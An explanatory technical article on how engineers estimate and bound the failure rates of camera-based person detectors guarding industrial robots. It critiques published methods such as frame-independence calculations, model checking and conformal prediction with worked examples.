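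The formula treats all the estimates as independent, which Zhao and colleagues concede is hard to justify. The frequencies must add up to 100%, so if one estimate is too low, another must be too high.

Their upper bound for the points in the square is surprisingly tight, at 0.4899% for an estimate of 0.4891%. It agrees with their formula only if the number they print as the variance is really a standard deviation. If the number is a variance, the bound is 0.88%. Yet on ordinary test points the classifier was wrong 1.80% of the time, well above either bound. They read the gap as a sign that the classifier is robust, but if the test points and the profile describe the same distribution, the estimate and the test error measure the same probability and should roughly agree. One possible cause of the gap is that the method labels cells without data by a majority vote of the classifier's own answers,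 so a cell that the classifier gets entirely wrong counts as entirely right.

### Why frequencies over images are hard to estimate

A point in the square has two coordinates, while a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers. Splitting the range of each number in half would give 2 to the power of 196,608 cells, a count about 59,000 digits long. No plant could collect enough images to estimate how often images fall in each cell, and nearly all the cells would stay empty.

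Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the method to images of this size from a simulated underwater robot. They used a variational autoencoder network to compress each image into eight numbers, and estimated frequencies over those eight. The images the network rebuilt from these numbers kept the essential features of the objects but blurred the background. In a factory, such compression could discard the shadow or haze that causes a miss, and the frequency estimate would then not measure how often it occurs.

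There are still too many cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues tested a random sample. Their confidence bound includes only the uncertainty from this sampling. They assume that errors in the estimated frequencies are negligible, so the bound would not account for the error if glare were three times as common as in the profile.

Both versions of the method also assume that the collected data represents actual use. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is often untrue, because developers usually gather similar amounts of data for every category. In the packing cell, a test set with equal numbers of encounters in normal light, dim light and glare would give a miss rate of 7.4% instead of 0.375%. Engineers can correct for this by weighting the results by how often each condition occurs in use. A plant could estimate those frequencies from months of ordinary camera images, without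 paying anyone to mark the people in them.

The method assumes that all small variations within each cell are equally likely, but real variations follow patterns. For example, a failing lamp darkens many pixels together.

### Nine frames in a row

The most direct attempt to turn a person detector's test results into a safety figure is *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, April 2026), from the research institute Fraunhofer IKS. The paper describes a laboratory version of a production hall, where people and automated vehicles move around a robot arm in the middle. The arm should stop for a person but keep working beside a vehicle. Three ceiling cameras record colour and depth from different angles.

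Kurzidem and colleagues built their test set by looking for scenes in which common detectors perform poorly, then recording more of them. The set includes people behind obstacles and people whose clothing covers them completely. Its 2,520 frames contain 7,532 labelled appearances of people, and the detector missed 1,897, or about 25.2%.

They set the limit for dangerous failures at performance level b, fewer than 0.00001 per hour. (Collaborative robots commonly have to meet level d, which is at least ten times stricter.) A miss rate of 25.2% is far too high, but the system can combine several frames. If it reports a person whenever at least one of n frames shows one, it misses the person only when all n frames do. Kurzidem and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest n that satisfies

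0.2518ⁿ < 0.00001

The probability of missing a person in eight consecutive frames is 0.000016, which is too high for level b, and in nine it is 0.000004. By this estimate, nine consecutive frames would meet level b, provided that the misses are statistically independent and the detector makes no systematic errors.

The paper's own tests show that errors are not independent from frame to frame. Some were systematic, caused by occlusion (a person carrying a box that hides most of the body from the camera), unusual poses (a person bending down to tie a shoe) and unexpected clothing. At 25 frames a second, nine frames last 0.36 seconds, and someone tying a shoe holds much the same pose throughout. The paper leaves these errors to the next round of development, so its calculation shows only what would follow if errors were independent and is not evidence that the detector meets level b.

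A small share of systematic misses is enough to undo the result. Suppose the detector misses 2% of encounters in every frame, perhaps because the worker is carrying a large box. To keep the average at 25.2%, it must miss 23.7% of frames in the other encounters. Nine misses in a row then have a probability of

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.237⁹ ≈ 0.02

This is 2%, about 5,000 times the 0.0004% that the independent calculation gives. Waiting for 90 frames would not lower it.

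Even if the detector has some chance of seeing the person in every encounter, assuming that misses are independent gives too low a probability when some encounters are harder than others. If the detector misses 5% of frames in half of all encounters and 45.4% in the other half, the average is again 25.2%. The probability of nine misses in a row is 0.04%, which is 100 times the figure obtained by assuming independence. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same effect in software. Programs written separately by different teams still tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others.

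The difficult test frames bias the result in the other direction. A detector that misses 25.2% of people in scenes chosen for their difficulty will probably miss fewer in ordinary work. But nobody knows the size of this bias or of the error from assuming independence, so the two can't be assumed to cancel. To use the test results in the weighted sum, an engineer would need a separate miss rate for each kind of scene and an estimate of how often each kind occurs.

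Engineers can avoid assuming that misses in successive frames are independent by testing whole encounters. They would record people walking up to the robot and count the encounters in which it misses the same person in nine successive frames. If this never happened in 300 encounters, they could state with 95% confidence that it happens in fewer than 1% of them. Confirming a rate of 0.0004% would take about 740,000 encounters.

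The nine-frame rule also raises the chance of a false alarm, which the calculation leaves out. If 1% of empty frames independently trigger a false alarm, then 8.6% of groups of nine empty frames contain at least one.

### From one decision to one hour

The calculation also compares figures in different units. The 0.000004 is the probability of a miss in one decision based on nine frames, while the limit of 0.00001 applies to an hour of operation. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), give a formula for converting between them. If a system makes K decisions an hour and each fails with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

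1 − (1 − p)^(K × t), or approximately 1 − e^(−K × t × p)

At an assumed 25 frames a second, the cameras record 90,000 frames an hour, enough for 10,000 decisions that use nine frames each. If a person is in view throughout, the probability of at least one missed decision in an hour is about 4%, which is 4,000 times the limit. The probability is lower if people are seldom near the robot, but with ten people approaching each hour and one decision for each, it would still be 0.004%, or four times the limit.

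If misses are independent from frame to frame, this mistake is easy to correct by basing each decision on 15 frames, which would bring the probability below the limit even with a person always in view. Collecting them would take 0.6 seconds, during which a person walks almost a metre. However, more frames cannot correct for systematic misses. If the detector misses the person in every frame during 2% of encounters, and ten people approach each hour, it misses one person every five hours on average, however many frames it combines.

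### Three million hours without a failure

A plant could instead run the complete system and count dangerous failures. If they occur at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−r × T). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million per hour, the test must be long enough that a system exactly at that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing:

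T = −ln(0.05) / 0.000001 ≈ 3,000,000 hours

One robot cell would have to run for 342 years without a failure, and 100 cells running day and night would need about three and a half years. A single failure during the test would raise the required running time to 4.7 million hours. Even for level b, one cell would have to run for 34 years without a failure.

These hours count only if people approach the robot as often as they will in use, and in the same conditions. Someone also has to notice each miss, which requires a second, more reliable way of detecting people.

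This argument dates from the early 1990s, when engineers were discussing software for aircraft. Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. If 10,000 copies ran at once, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should conclude from t₀ hours without a failure. They put the probability of another t hours without one at

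t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of no failure in the next 1,000 hours is 50%, and the chance of no failure in the next 9,000 hours, about a year, is 10%.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix one software fault can introduce another, and that only a long new run without failures gives confidence that it has not. Retraining a detector raises the same problem, because training it on new images of dim aisles may make it worse at recognising people in glare.

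Replaying recorded images on many computers can shorten the test. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agree that faster computers have made very large simulated tests feasible, but add that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the program that checks the answers are trustworthy. With a detector, engineers also have to ask whether the recordings resemble the plant, because repeatedly replaying images from one bright afternoon provides no evidence about winter evenings.

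### What can replace some of the testing

Engineers can test a system for less time if they already have good reason to trust it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues develop this idea for self-driving cars with a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with prior knowledge and avoids optimistic assumptions about what the engineers do not know.

A simplified example shows how much this can save. Suppose earlier evidence justifies 90% confidence that the failure rate is no more than one in ten million per hour, and the plant wants 95% confidence that it is no more than one in a million. The most pessimistic assumption consistent with this evidence is that the rate is either exactly one in ten million or just above one in a million. At the start, the odds of the lower rate are 9 to 1. After T hours without a failure, they are

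9 × e^(0.0000009 × T) to 1

where 0.0000009 is the difference between the two rates. The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, after about 830,000 hours, little more than a quarter of the three million. But if the earlier evidence justified only 50% confidence, the test would take 3.3 million hours, so weak evidence saves nothing.

Strong prior evidence is hard to obtain. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous projects. For someone who knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) / (n + 2), so eight successful robot cells would justify 90% confidence in the ninth. But to count a cell as a success, somebody must already have shown that its failure rate is below one in ten million per hour, and the ninth cell must be similar to the other eight. *Assessing safety critical systems from operational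 testing* argues that machine learning, which learned detectors rely on, rules out most of the established ways of gaining assurance and so makes testing in real operation even more important.

A structured safety argument can also reduce how reliable the classifier needs to be, by showing how much of the risk depends on it. For their underwater robot, Dong and colleagues considered what would happen if data passing between its components were late, wrong or missing. They drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces how such errors could lead to an accident. One path ran from a misclassified object to the robot coming too close to equipment it was inspecting. Engineers can assign a probability to each step and work out how reliable the classifier has to be.

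In a robot cell, such an analysis might find that only one miss in 100 endangers anyone, because the worker is usually out of the robot's reach. The detector could then miss people 100 times as often for the same risk. But the one-in-100 figure is an estimate of how people behave in that workplace, and it can be wrong in the same way as an estimate of how often glare occurs. A fault tree can also omit a path to an accident.

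The possibility that the whole analysis is wrong may matter more than the number it produces. In a talk, Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observed that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the failure rate at one in a million per hour but has a 10% chance of a serious mistake, in which case the rate is really one in 10,000. The expected rate is

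0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.0000109

This is 11 times the claimed rate, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. Refining the analysis to lower the claimed rate to one in ten million would hardly change the result.

Littlewood and Strigini think the limit set by such problems depends on the system and on the evidence that engineers can collect about it. In 2011 they wrote that others had wrongly credited them with fixed limits for all systems, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000 each time a safety system has to act.

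### Too little data, or the wrong data

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish two sources of error in forecasts from past experience. The sample may be too small, or the new case may not belong to the population the sample came from. More data of the same kind reduces only the first source of error.

Suppose the packing cell's engineers test in early summer, when glare affects 1% of encounters, and measure a miss rate of 0.375%. Over the whole year, glare affects 3% of encounters and the true miss rate is 0.773%.

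| Encounters tested | Measured miss rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.375% | 0.26% to 0.49% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.375% | 0.36% to 0.39% |

The larger test narrows the interval around a miss probability that is wrong for autumn. Its confidence level is correct for early summer, but the engineers could not tell from the data that autumn will be different.

To reduce the second error, engineers need observations from the times and situations the test left out, such as low winter sun, the night shift, cleaning and restarts. A few days of recording in each season can reduce this error more than another million encounters in June. The plant also has to update the profile when it moves a machine, changes its working hours or replaces the lamps.

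Some doubt about the profile will remain, and Littlewood and Strigini recommend expressing it as a probability too. If the engineers assign a 70% probability to the profile with 1% glare and 30% to the one with 3%, the expected miss rate is 0.49%. The 70% is a judgement that other engineers may disagree with, but reporting only 0.375% would hide that anyone had made a judgement.

Engineers can also work out how wrong the profile could be before the result becomes unacceptable. If the plant can tolerate a miss rate of 0.5%, glare can affect up to 1.6% of encounters, provided the other conditions stay the same. Checking whether glare stays below 1.6% is easier than finding its exact frequency. Engineers could do this for a whole year with a light sensor beside the camera and a count of people entering the cell, without labelling any images.

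## What do published safety guarantees for camera-guided robots establish?

A miss rate describes only the camera system. The arm may still stop in time after a late detection, or it may hit someone whom the camera detected but located half a metre from their true position. Researchers have two main methods for deriving a claim about the whole robot from its perception errors. Probabilistic model checking suits robots that sort situations into categories, and conformal prediction suits robots that estimate where a person is and where they will move next.

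### From a table of errors to a model of the robot

Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, present a model-checking method called DeepDECS. It represents the robot as a Markov chain, which is a list of states with a probability for each move from one state to another. Their main example is a mobile robot that could carry goods through a warehouse. At each waypoint, a classifier predicts whether the robot is on a collision course with another moving object. Its errors on 49,000 test cases were:

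| True situation | Classifier predicts a collision | Classifier predicts a clear path |
|---|---|---|
| Collision course | 5,088 | 533 |
| Clear path | 9,713 | 33,666 |

The classifier misses 9.5% of collision courses and raises a false alarm on 22.4% of clear paths. DeepDECS starts from a model of a robot with perfect perception and replaces each correct observation with the classifier's possible outputs, weighted by these rates. In the resulting model, a real collision course produces the output "collision" with a probability of 90.5% and "clear path" with a probability of 9.5%.

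In the example, another object is nearby 80% of the time, and 25% of those objects are on a collision course. Suppose the robot waits and looks again whenever the classifier predicts a collision, and otherwise drives on. Each look then leads to a collision with a probability of

0.8 × 0.25 × 0.095 = 0.019

and to a wait with a probability of

0.8 × (0.25 × 0.905 + 0.75 × 0.224) = 0.315

On each attempt, the robot has a 0.019 probability of colliding and a 0.315 probability of waiting. After a wait, it faces the same probabilities again, so the probability that it collides before the next waypoint is 0.019 / (1 − 0.315), or 2.8%. If it never waited, the probability would be 20%.

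Larger models need a program called a probabilistic model checker to do this calculation. DeepDECS runs one on many possible controllers, discards those that collide too often, and keeps the ones with the best trade-offs between collisions and travel time. It can also use separate error tables for classifier outputs that pass or fail an extra check, such as having a confidence score of at least 0.8. Predictions of a clear path were wrong 0.7% of the time when they passed this check and 4.0% of the time when they failed it. A controller can therefore have the robot drive on when such a prediction passes and wait more often when it fails.

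The safety standard in this example is far below what a robot cell needs. Calinescu and colleagues required only a 90% chance of a journey without a collision, and assumed that collisions would not be catastrophic. The classifier's inputs were simulated positions and speeds, not camera images.

The calculation is also accurate only if the error table is accurate. If the classifier missed three times as many collision courses in dim light, the true collision probability would be 7.9%, but the calculation would still give 2.8%. Calinescu and colleagues say their guarantees hold only for the assumed operational design domain, and give the example of an outdoor camera system trained in summer that later has to work in snow. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends the method to check for distribution shift while the robot runs, then update both the network and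 the controller.

### One table for two kinds of light

Calculating error rates from all test images together can hide a dangerous condition. TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) derived its error rates from a single set of 11,108 test images. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues calculated separate rates for bright and dark images. The network's heading estimates were right for 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones.

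They then calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline within 40 steps. They allowed only starting conditions that put the aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight ahead at least 90% of the time, and the figures are for the worst of these.

| Light during the 40 steps | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
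| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Pooled table | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times the figure for a bright day and little more than half the figure for the dark. It is calculated as if the light changed at random from one image to the next, in proportion to the bright and dark images that happened to be collected.

If engineers do not know how often each condition will occur, they can use a bound that holds for any order of conditions. Provided that the probability of failure in each period is at most ε, whatever the light, the probability of a failure in k periods is at most

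1 − (1 − ε)^k

Watson and colleagues prove this for cases where each period leaves the system in a state from which the same limit applies to the next. With ε at 1%, the bound for 20 periods is 18%. The bound doesn't require an operational profile, but the worst condition determines ε, so a plant with one very dark aisle gets a poor guarantee for the whole site.

Like the nine-frame calculation, these models treat successive errors as independent given the aircraft's state and the light, even with separate tables. They would therefore underestimate how far the aircraft drifts when an error persists, for example when a shadow pushes ten estimates in a row to the left.

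*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single probabilities with intervals. In the warehouse example, 533 misses in 5,621 cases are consistent with a true miss rate of about 8.7% to 10.2%, and the model checker finds the worst result that any rate in this range allows. Before using the robot somewhere new, engineers collect data there and calculate how likely it is that the new error rates lie within the intervals. If the classifier missed 20 of 100 collision courses in a dim hall, that probability would be below 1%, and the old guarantee would offer almost no assurance there. The probability would also be low in a hall where the classifier made far fewer errors, so a low probability does not always mean danger. Peper and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, one of which was driving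 a car up a hill.

### Conformal prediction with nine errors

A robot arm that works beside people needs a bound on how far a person's hand could be from its predicted position. Conformal prediction provides one by turning a model's outputs into sets that contain the true value with a chosen probability, called the coverage.

Suppose engineers compare nine predicted wrist positions with the true ones. These nine cases are the calibration set, held-out data that the model did not learn from, and the errors in centimetres, from smallest to largest, are:

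1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11, 19

To get 80% coverage, they calculate 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8 and take the eighth smallest error, which is 11 centimetres. From then on, they draw a sphere of that radius around every predicted wrist position.

This works because, if the new error and the nine old ones all come about in the same way, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest among the ten. It has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case it is no larger than 11 centimetres. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the prediction model can be poor, although a poor model needs larger spheres.

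The phrase "in the same way" refers to exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration data and new data would not change their joint probability. If the calibration set comes from a bright hall and dim light doubles every error, a new error in dim light is more likely to rank near the top. Only five of the nine errors would be at or below 11 centimetres after doubling, so the real coverage would be closer to 56% than to 80%.

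Like calibration, coverage is an average over a mix of conditions. If 90% of cases are bright and 10% are dim, and the spheres contain the wrist in 85% of the bright cases but only 35% of the dim ones, overall coverage is still 80%.

Coverage of 99.99% requires at least 9,999 calibration cases, because with fewer the rule requires an error larger than any in the calibration set. Successive video frames add little information because they are nearly identical.

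### How the system of Thumm and colleagues works

The most complete attempt to carry a conformal guarantee through to a robot arm is by Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*. Their system follows a person's body and stops the arm before the two can touch. It works in six steps:

1. Two cameras record the person from different positions. The network YOLO26 marks 13 joints in each image and estimates how uncertain each position is.
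2. The system combines the two views to calculate where each joint is in three dimensions, and carries the uncertainty along. The 13 joints together make up the person's pose.
3. A second network takes the last 50 poses, which cover two seconds, and predicts the next ten, which cover 0.4 seconds. It also predicts how widely each joint's true position may vary around the estimate.
4. Conformal prediction turns each predicted joint position into a sphere. The calibration does not use the error in centimetres, but the error divided by the predicted spread. If the chosen quantile of these ratios is 5, a wrist with a spread of 2 centimetres gets a radius of 10 centimetres, and a partly hidden wrist with a spread of 6 gets 30.
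5. The system joins neighbouring spheres into capsules that enclose the arms, legs and other body parts. Between two predicted moments, the spheres grow at 2 metres a second.
6. A program called SARA shield plans the arm's next movement together with a braking movement that would follow it. If the space the arm would sweep through doesn't overlap with any capsule, the arm may make the movement. Otherwise it continues with the last plan that passed, which ends in a stop.

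The last step repeats every 4 milliseconds. Because the arm starts from a standstill and always has a checked way to stop, it cannot hit the person as long as the person stays inside the capsules. A perception error therefore matters only if a joint leaves its sphere.

### Replacing suspect poses

Two gradient-based monitors check for unfamiliar images and unfamiliar movements. Thumm and colleagues set them to flag about 10% of normal inputs. Each prediction needs 50 poses, so discarding every flagged pose would halt the system. Even if the monitor flagged only 5% of poses, 92.3% of the groups of 50 would contain at least one flagged pose.

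When the monitor flags an image, the system replaces the pose from that image with the one it had predicted for that moment. It accepts a new motion prediction only if the last three poses came from unflagged images and the movement also looks familiar. Until then, it keeps using the old prediction, which runs out after ten frames.

On recorded test data, reusing earlier predictions reduced the share of times without enough valid poses from 16.57% to 12.63% and increased the average position error from 54.1 to 55.2 millimetres. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that the conformal guarantee does not cover reused predictions, but they argue that an old prediction is more likely to resemble the calibration data than an unfamiliar image is. This is plausible for half a second of glare, but less so if the person changes direction while the cameras cannot see them.

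The evidence that the monitors detect dangerous conditions is weak. The image monitor separated pictures of people from pictures of tigers with an AUROC of 0.998, and the movement monitor detected movements whose frames had been shuffled with an AUROC of 0.986. Neither test resembles workplace conditions such as a failed lamp or a worker behind a crate. In the main safety test, filtering out flagged inputs removed only 2 of the 436 predictions in which a joint left its sphere. The image monitor also checks only the first camera's picture, so a smear on the second camera's lens could go unnoticed.

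Speed is another open problem. On a powerful desktop computer, one pass through the system took a median of 66 milliseconds, more than half of it for the image monitor. That is longer than the 40 milliseconds between images at 25 frames a second. Thumm and colleagues list guaranteed response times as future work.

### What smaller safety regions cost

The usual alternative to predicting a person's movement is to assume the worst case. The standard ISO 13855 assumes a person can move at up to 2 metres a second in any direction, so the region they might occupy grows quickly. Thumm and colleagues compared this approach with three versions of their own system on recordings from Human3.6M, a large collection of body movements filmed in a laboratory.

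| Method | Median volume of a sphere | Joint positions outside their spheres | Upper bound on dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13855 motion model | 0.686 m³ | 5 per million | 0.16 per million hours |
| Learned model, separate margin for each joint and moment | 0.090 m³ | 160 per million | 0.95 per million hours |
| Learned model, one margin for all | 0.413 m³ | 1 per million | 0.019 per million hours |
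| Learned model without conformal calibration | 0.011 m³ | 6,800 per million | 16,100 per million hours |

In the main result, the learned model's median volume is 7.6 times smaller than the ISO model's. The radius shrinks only by about half, from about 55 centimetres to 28, but this is still useful because the arm can keep working with a person 27 centimetres closer.

Joints left the learned model's smaller spheres 32 times as often as they left the ISO spheres, and the bound on dangerous failures was almost six times as high. With one margin for all joints, the learned model's bound is below the ISO model's and its median volume is 1.7 times smaller. That reduction is a fairer measure of what the learned model gains without giving up safety. But this version's largest spheres are bigger than the ISO model's, so the robot would sometimes have to stop for someone further away.

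The last row gives the best evidence for conformal prediction. Using the model's uncertainty estimates without calibration raises the bound on dangerous failures to one in about 62 hours.

Even with calibration, the spheres missed 160 joint positions per million, against a target of 100. Thumm and colleagues calibrated the system on half of the recordings of one person and tested it on another person. Two people with different builds and habits are not exchangeable, which may explain the gap.

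### Where the hourly figure comes from

Thumm and colleagues report a PFHd of at most 9.5 in ten million, with 99.999% confidence. This is just inside the range for performance level d, which ends at ten in ten million. They multiply three numbers:

PFHd = checks per hour × P(a joint leaves its sphere) × P(danger, given that a joint has left its sphere)

One check every 4 milliseconds makes 900,000 checks an hour. The second number, 1.3%, is much higher than the 0.016% in the table because each prediction consists of 130 spheres, one for each of 13 joints at ten moments, and counts as a failure if any sphere misses. The 1.3% seems to be an upper confidence limit rather than the failure rate observed in the test, since the published bound follows only if the limit is already included.

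The third number comes from a simulation. Most prediction failures are harmless because the arm is nowhere near the joint in question. To find out how many are not, Thumm and colleagues replayed the failed predictions at random positions and angles within 10 metres of a simulated robot that was picking up and putting down objects. Out of 265 billion placements, 4 led to a contact that the safety check had not foreseen. With so few events, the true probability could be about five times the observed one, so the upper limit is roughly 8.1 in 100 billion. The product is

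900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷

The formula is conservative in that it counts every check separately, so a single dangerous episode lasting 20 milliseconds counts as five failures.

The 265 billion placements give a false sense of precision. They are replays of about 436 failed predictions, each replayed some 600 million times. Many of those predictions overlap in time, and all come from one person. More replays reduce only the uncertainty about where the person stands. The 99.999% confidence covers the random positions and the limited number of recorded movements, but not the choice of person or workplace.

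### If people work closer or for longer

In the simulation, the person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour, or about 4% of the time. This share is a choice, and the bound depends on it directly. Suppose that dangerous failures happen only while the person is in the robot's path, that they are equally likely in every minute spent there, and that joints leave their spheres as often as in the test. The bound then grows in proportion to the time:

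| Minutes per hour in the robot's path | Bound per million hours | Performance level with that range |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.95 | d |
| 5 | 2.1 | c |
| 10 | 4.1 | b |
| 30 | 12 | a |

Only about seven more seconds an hour would put the bound outside the range for level d. Someone who occasionally passes the robot to collect a finished pallet might stay within 2.3 minutes an hour, but someone who assembles parts together with the arm would not.

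Distance has a similar effect. If the simulated positions are spread evenly over the floor, halving the radius of the simulated area from 10 metres to 5 puts the person near the robot four times as often, and the bound rises to 3.8 per million hours. If the distances are spread evenly instead, the bound only doubles, to 1.9. Both results are outside level d. Many robot cells are even smaller than the reduced area, at less than 5 metres from wall to wall.

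These estimates are probably too low for close work because they leave out the greater occlusion within reach of the arm. If that occlusion doubled the share of failed predictions, the bound would double again, even if the number of minutes in the robot's path stayed the same.

A plant could apply the same method to its own figures by measuring how long people spend in the robot's path and simulating positions to match. It could also switch to the version with one margin for all joints. By the same proportional reasoning, that version would have about 0.5 dangerous failures per million hours, still below one, even if a person were in the robot's path all the time. However, it uses larger spheres, and the result would still depend on the same recordings.

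### What the recordings leave out

Thumm and colleagues used Human3.6M recordings of seven people: five for training, one for validation and calibration, and one for testing. These people perform everyday activities in a well-lit laboratory, without pallets, steam or protective suits. If a new worker and the test person were drawn at random from the same population, the system would have an even chance of failing more often with the new worker than with the test person. Testing with many more people would show how much failure rates vary from person to person.

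The system assumes that exactly one person is present throughout, and the paper leaves arrivals and departures to future work. The system treats any frame in which it detects nobody as suspect, which is sensible when one person is known to be there. But with two workers in view, it could detect one and miss the other without triggering that warning. The bound does not cover that case, or someone walking in from behind a machine.

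Thumm and colleagues also removed all movements in which any body part was faster than 2 metres a second, because the ISO model assumes that such movements do not occur. This makes the comparison with the ISO model consistent, but it means that the coverage and the hourly bound do not account for these faster movements. A worker who stumbles or grabs at a falling part can move a hand faster than 2 metres a second, and sudden movements are hard to predict from the previous two seconds.

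The system has also run on a real robot arm, which stopped in every trial before the operator could reach it, but the paper does not give the number of trials. The hourly bound does not apply to this setup because it used a single camera with a depth sensor instead of the two cameras used for the recordings.

Thumm and colleagues describe their bound as necessary but not sufficient for level d. ISO 13849-1 also requires a suitable control architecture, self-checks that detect enough of the possible faults, and measures against software errors and against single causes that disable several parts at once. Their system has a single channel, so no second, independent path would stop the arm if a camera or the computer failed. They conclude that the system alone cannot meet the requirements for a fault-tolerant architecture.

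## Can a guarantee survive a change in the distribution?

A conformal guarantee loses coverage when the workplace stops resembling the calibration data, and the total variation distance limits how much it can lose. This distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. The event of interest here is a failure of the prediction set, such as leaving out "person" when a person is present. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), a paper on when to end long computations, gives the limit as

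coverage ≥ 1 − α − ρ

Here α is the failure probability the engineers chose, and ρ is the largest distance they allow for between the calibration and working distributions.

Suppose engineers calibrate a system to miss a person in at most 0.01% of encounters. Their calibration data contain no glare, but glare affects 1% of encounters in use, and nothing else has changed. The distance between the two distributions is 1%, so the provable limit on misses rises from 0.01% to 1.01%, about a hundredfold.

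That is the worst case. The actual miss rate depends on how the detector performs in glare:

| Share of people missed in glare | Miss rate over all encounters |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 0.21% |
| 100% | 1.01% |

The provable limit has to allow for the last row because the calibration data don't rule it out. To reduce the added term to the original target, the engineers would have to show that glare and all other missing conditions together affect no more than 0.01% of encounters. For 95% confidence, they would need about 30,000 independent encounters without any of these conditions.

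Too much glare in the calibration data raises the limit on failure probability far less than too little. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) prove in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that if a share ε of the calibration data comes from conditions that don't occur in the workplace, the failure probability is at most α / (1 − ε), provided that the cases are independent. For α = 0.01%, the limit is 0.0101% with 1% glare in calibration and none in use, and only 0.0124% with 20% glare in calibration and 1% in use. The extra glare does lead to larger prediction sets and more needless stops, because the sets have to fit a harder mix of cases.

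The distance between two sets of images can also overstate the danger. If a plant repaints its floor, every image changes and the distance may be close to 100%, yet the errors in a worker's estimated wrist position may stay the same. Barber and colleagues show that the guarantee needs only the distance between the distributions of these errors, which is never larger than the distance between the distributions of the data. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the limit further by using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the basis of the press shop's batch test. In one of its examples, this distance supports a guarantee of 90% coverage, while total variation supports no guarantee.

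But engineers need the true wrist positions in the repainted hall to compare the errors, and with those measurements they could recalibrate instead. Images alone are easier to collect, but *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate total variation without knowing the probability densities, and proposes other ways to estimate the loss of coverage.

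### Reweighting the calibration data

If engineers know how the mix of conditions has changed, they can correct for it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case a weight equal to the likelihood ratio

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where q(x) is the probability density of input x in use and p(x) is its density in the calibration data. Cases that will become more common count for more when the method sets the size of the prediction set.

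The nine wrist errors in the earlier example were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11 and 19 centimetres, and the ordinary method uses a radius of 11 centimetres for 80% coverage. Suppose the three largest errors came from dim light, which makes up a third of the calibration cases but will make up two-thirds of the cases in winter. Each dim case then gets a weight of 2 and each bright case 0.5. If the new case is dim, it adds another 2, which brings the total weight to 11. The radius must cover errors with a combined weight of at least 80% of that, or 8.8. Errors up to 11 centimetres have a combined weight of only 7, so the radius grows to 19 centimetres, where the combined weight is 9.

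This replaces exchangeability with two other assumptions. The correct label for a given image must stay the same, and the engineers must know the ratio or estimate it well. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) calls this case somewhat restricted but practical. Estimating the ratio for whole images has the same problem as estimating how often each image occurs. A plant could instead estimate it for a few named conditions, perhaps with a light sensor, but the correction would then leave out any change the sensor does not register.

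Weighting also can't make up for conditions that are missing from the calibration data. *KMM-CP* (2026), which develops the method further, formally requires that anything that can occur in use also be possible in the calibration distribution. If glare has a 1% share in use but no share in calibration, calculating the ratio would mean dividing by zero.

A few recorded cases may not be enough either. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 for one group of inputs and 0.99 for the rest, as happens when a condition grows from about 0.05% of cases to about 1%. Under older bounds, the calibration set counts as if it were 21 times smaller. Pournaderi's bound depends on averages of the ratio instead of its maximum, so a high ratio for rare inputs need not weaken the guarantee as much.

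At very strict coverage targets, the shortage of glare cases still affects the prediction sets themselves. With 10,000 calibration cases, only about five would show glare. A new case in glare has a weight of 21 out of a total of about 10,000, or 0.2%. For 99.99% coverage, the sphere is finite only if that weight is at most 0.01% of the total, so the method returns an infinitely large sphere and the robot has to stop. A finite sphere would require about 210,000 calibration cases.

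### Giving old data less weight

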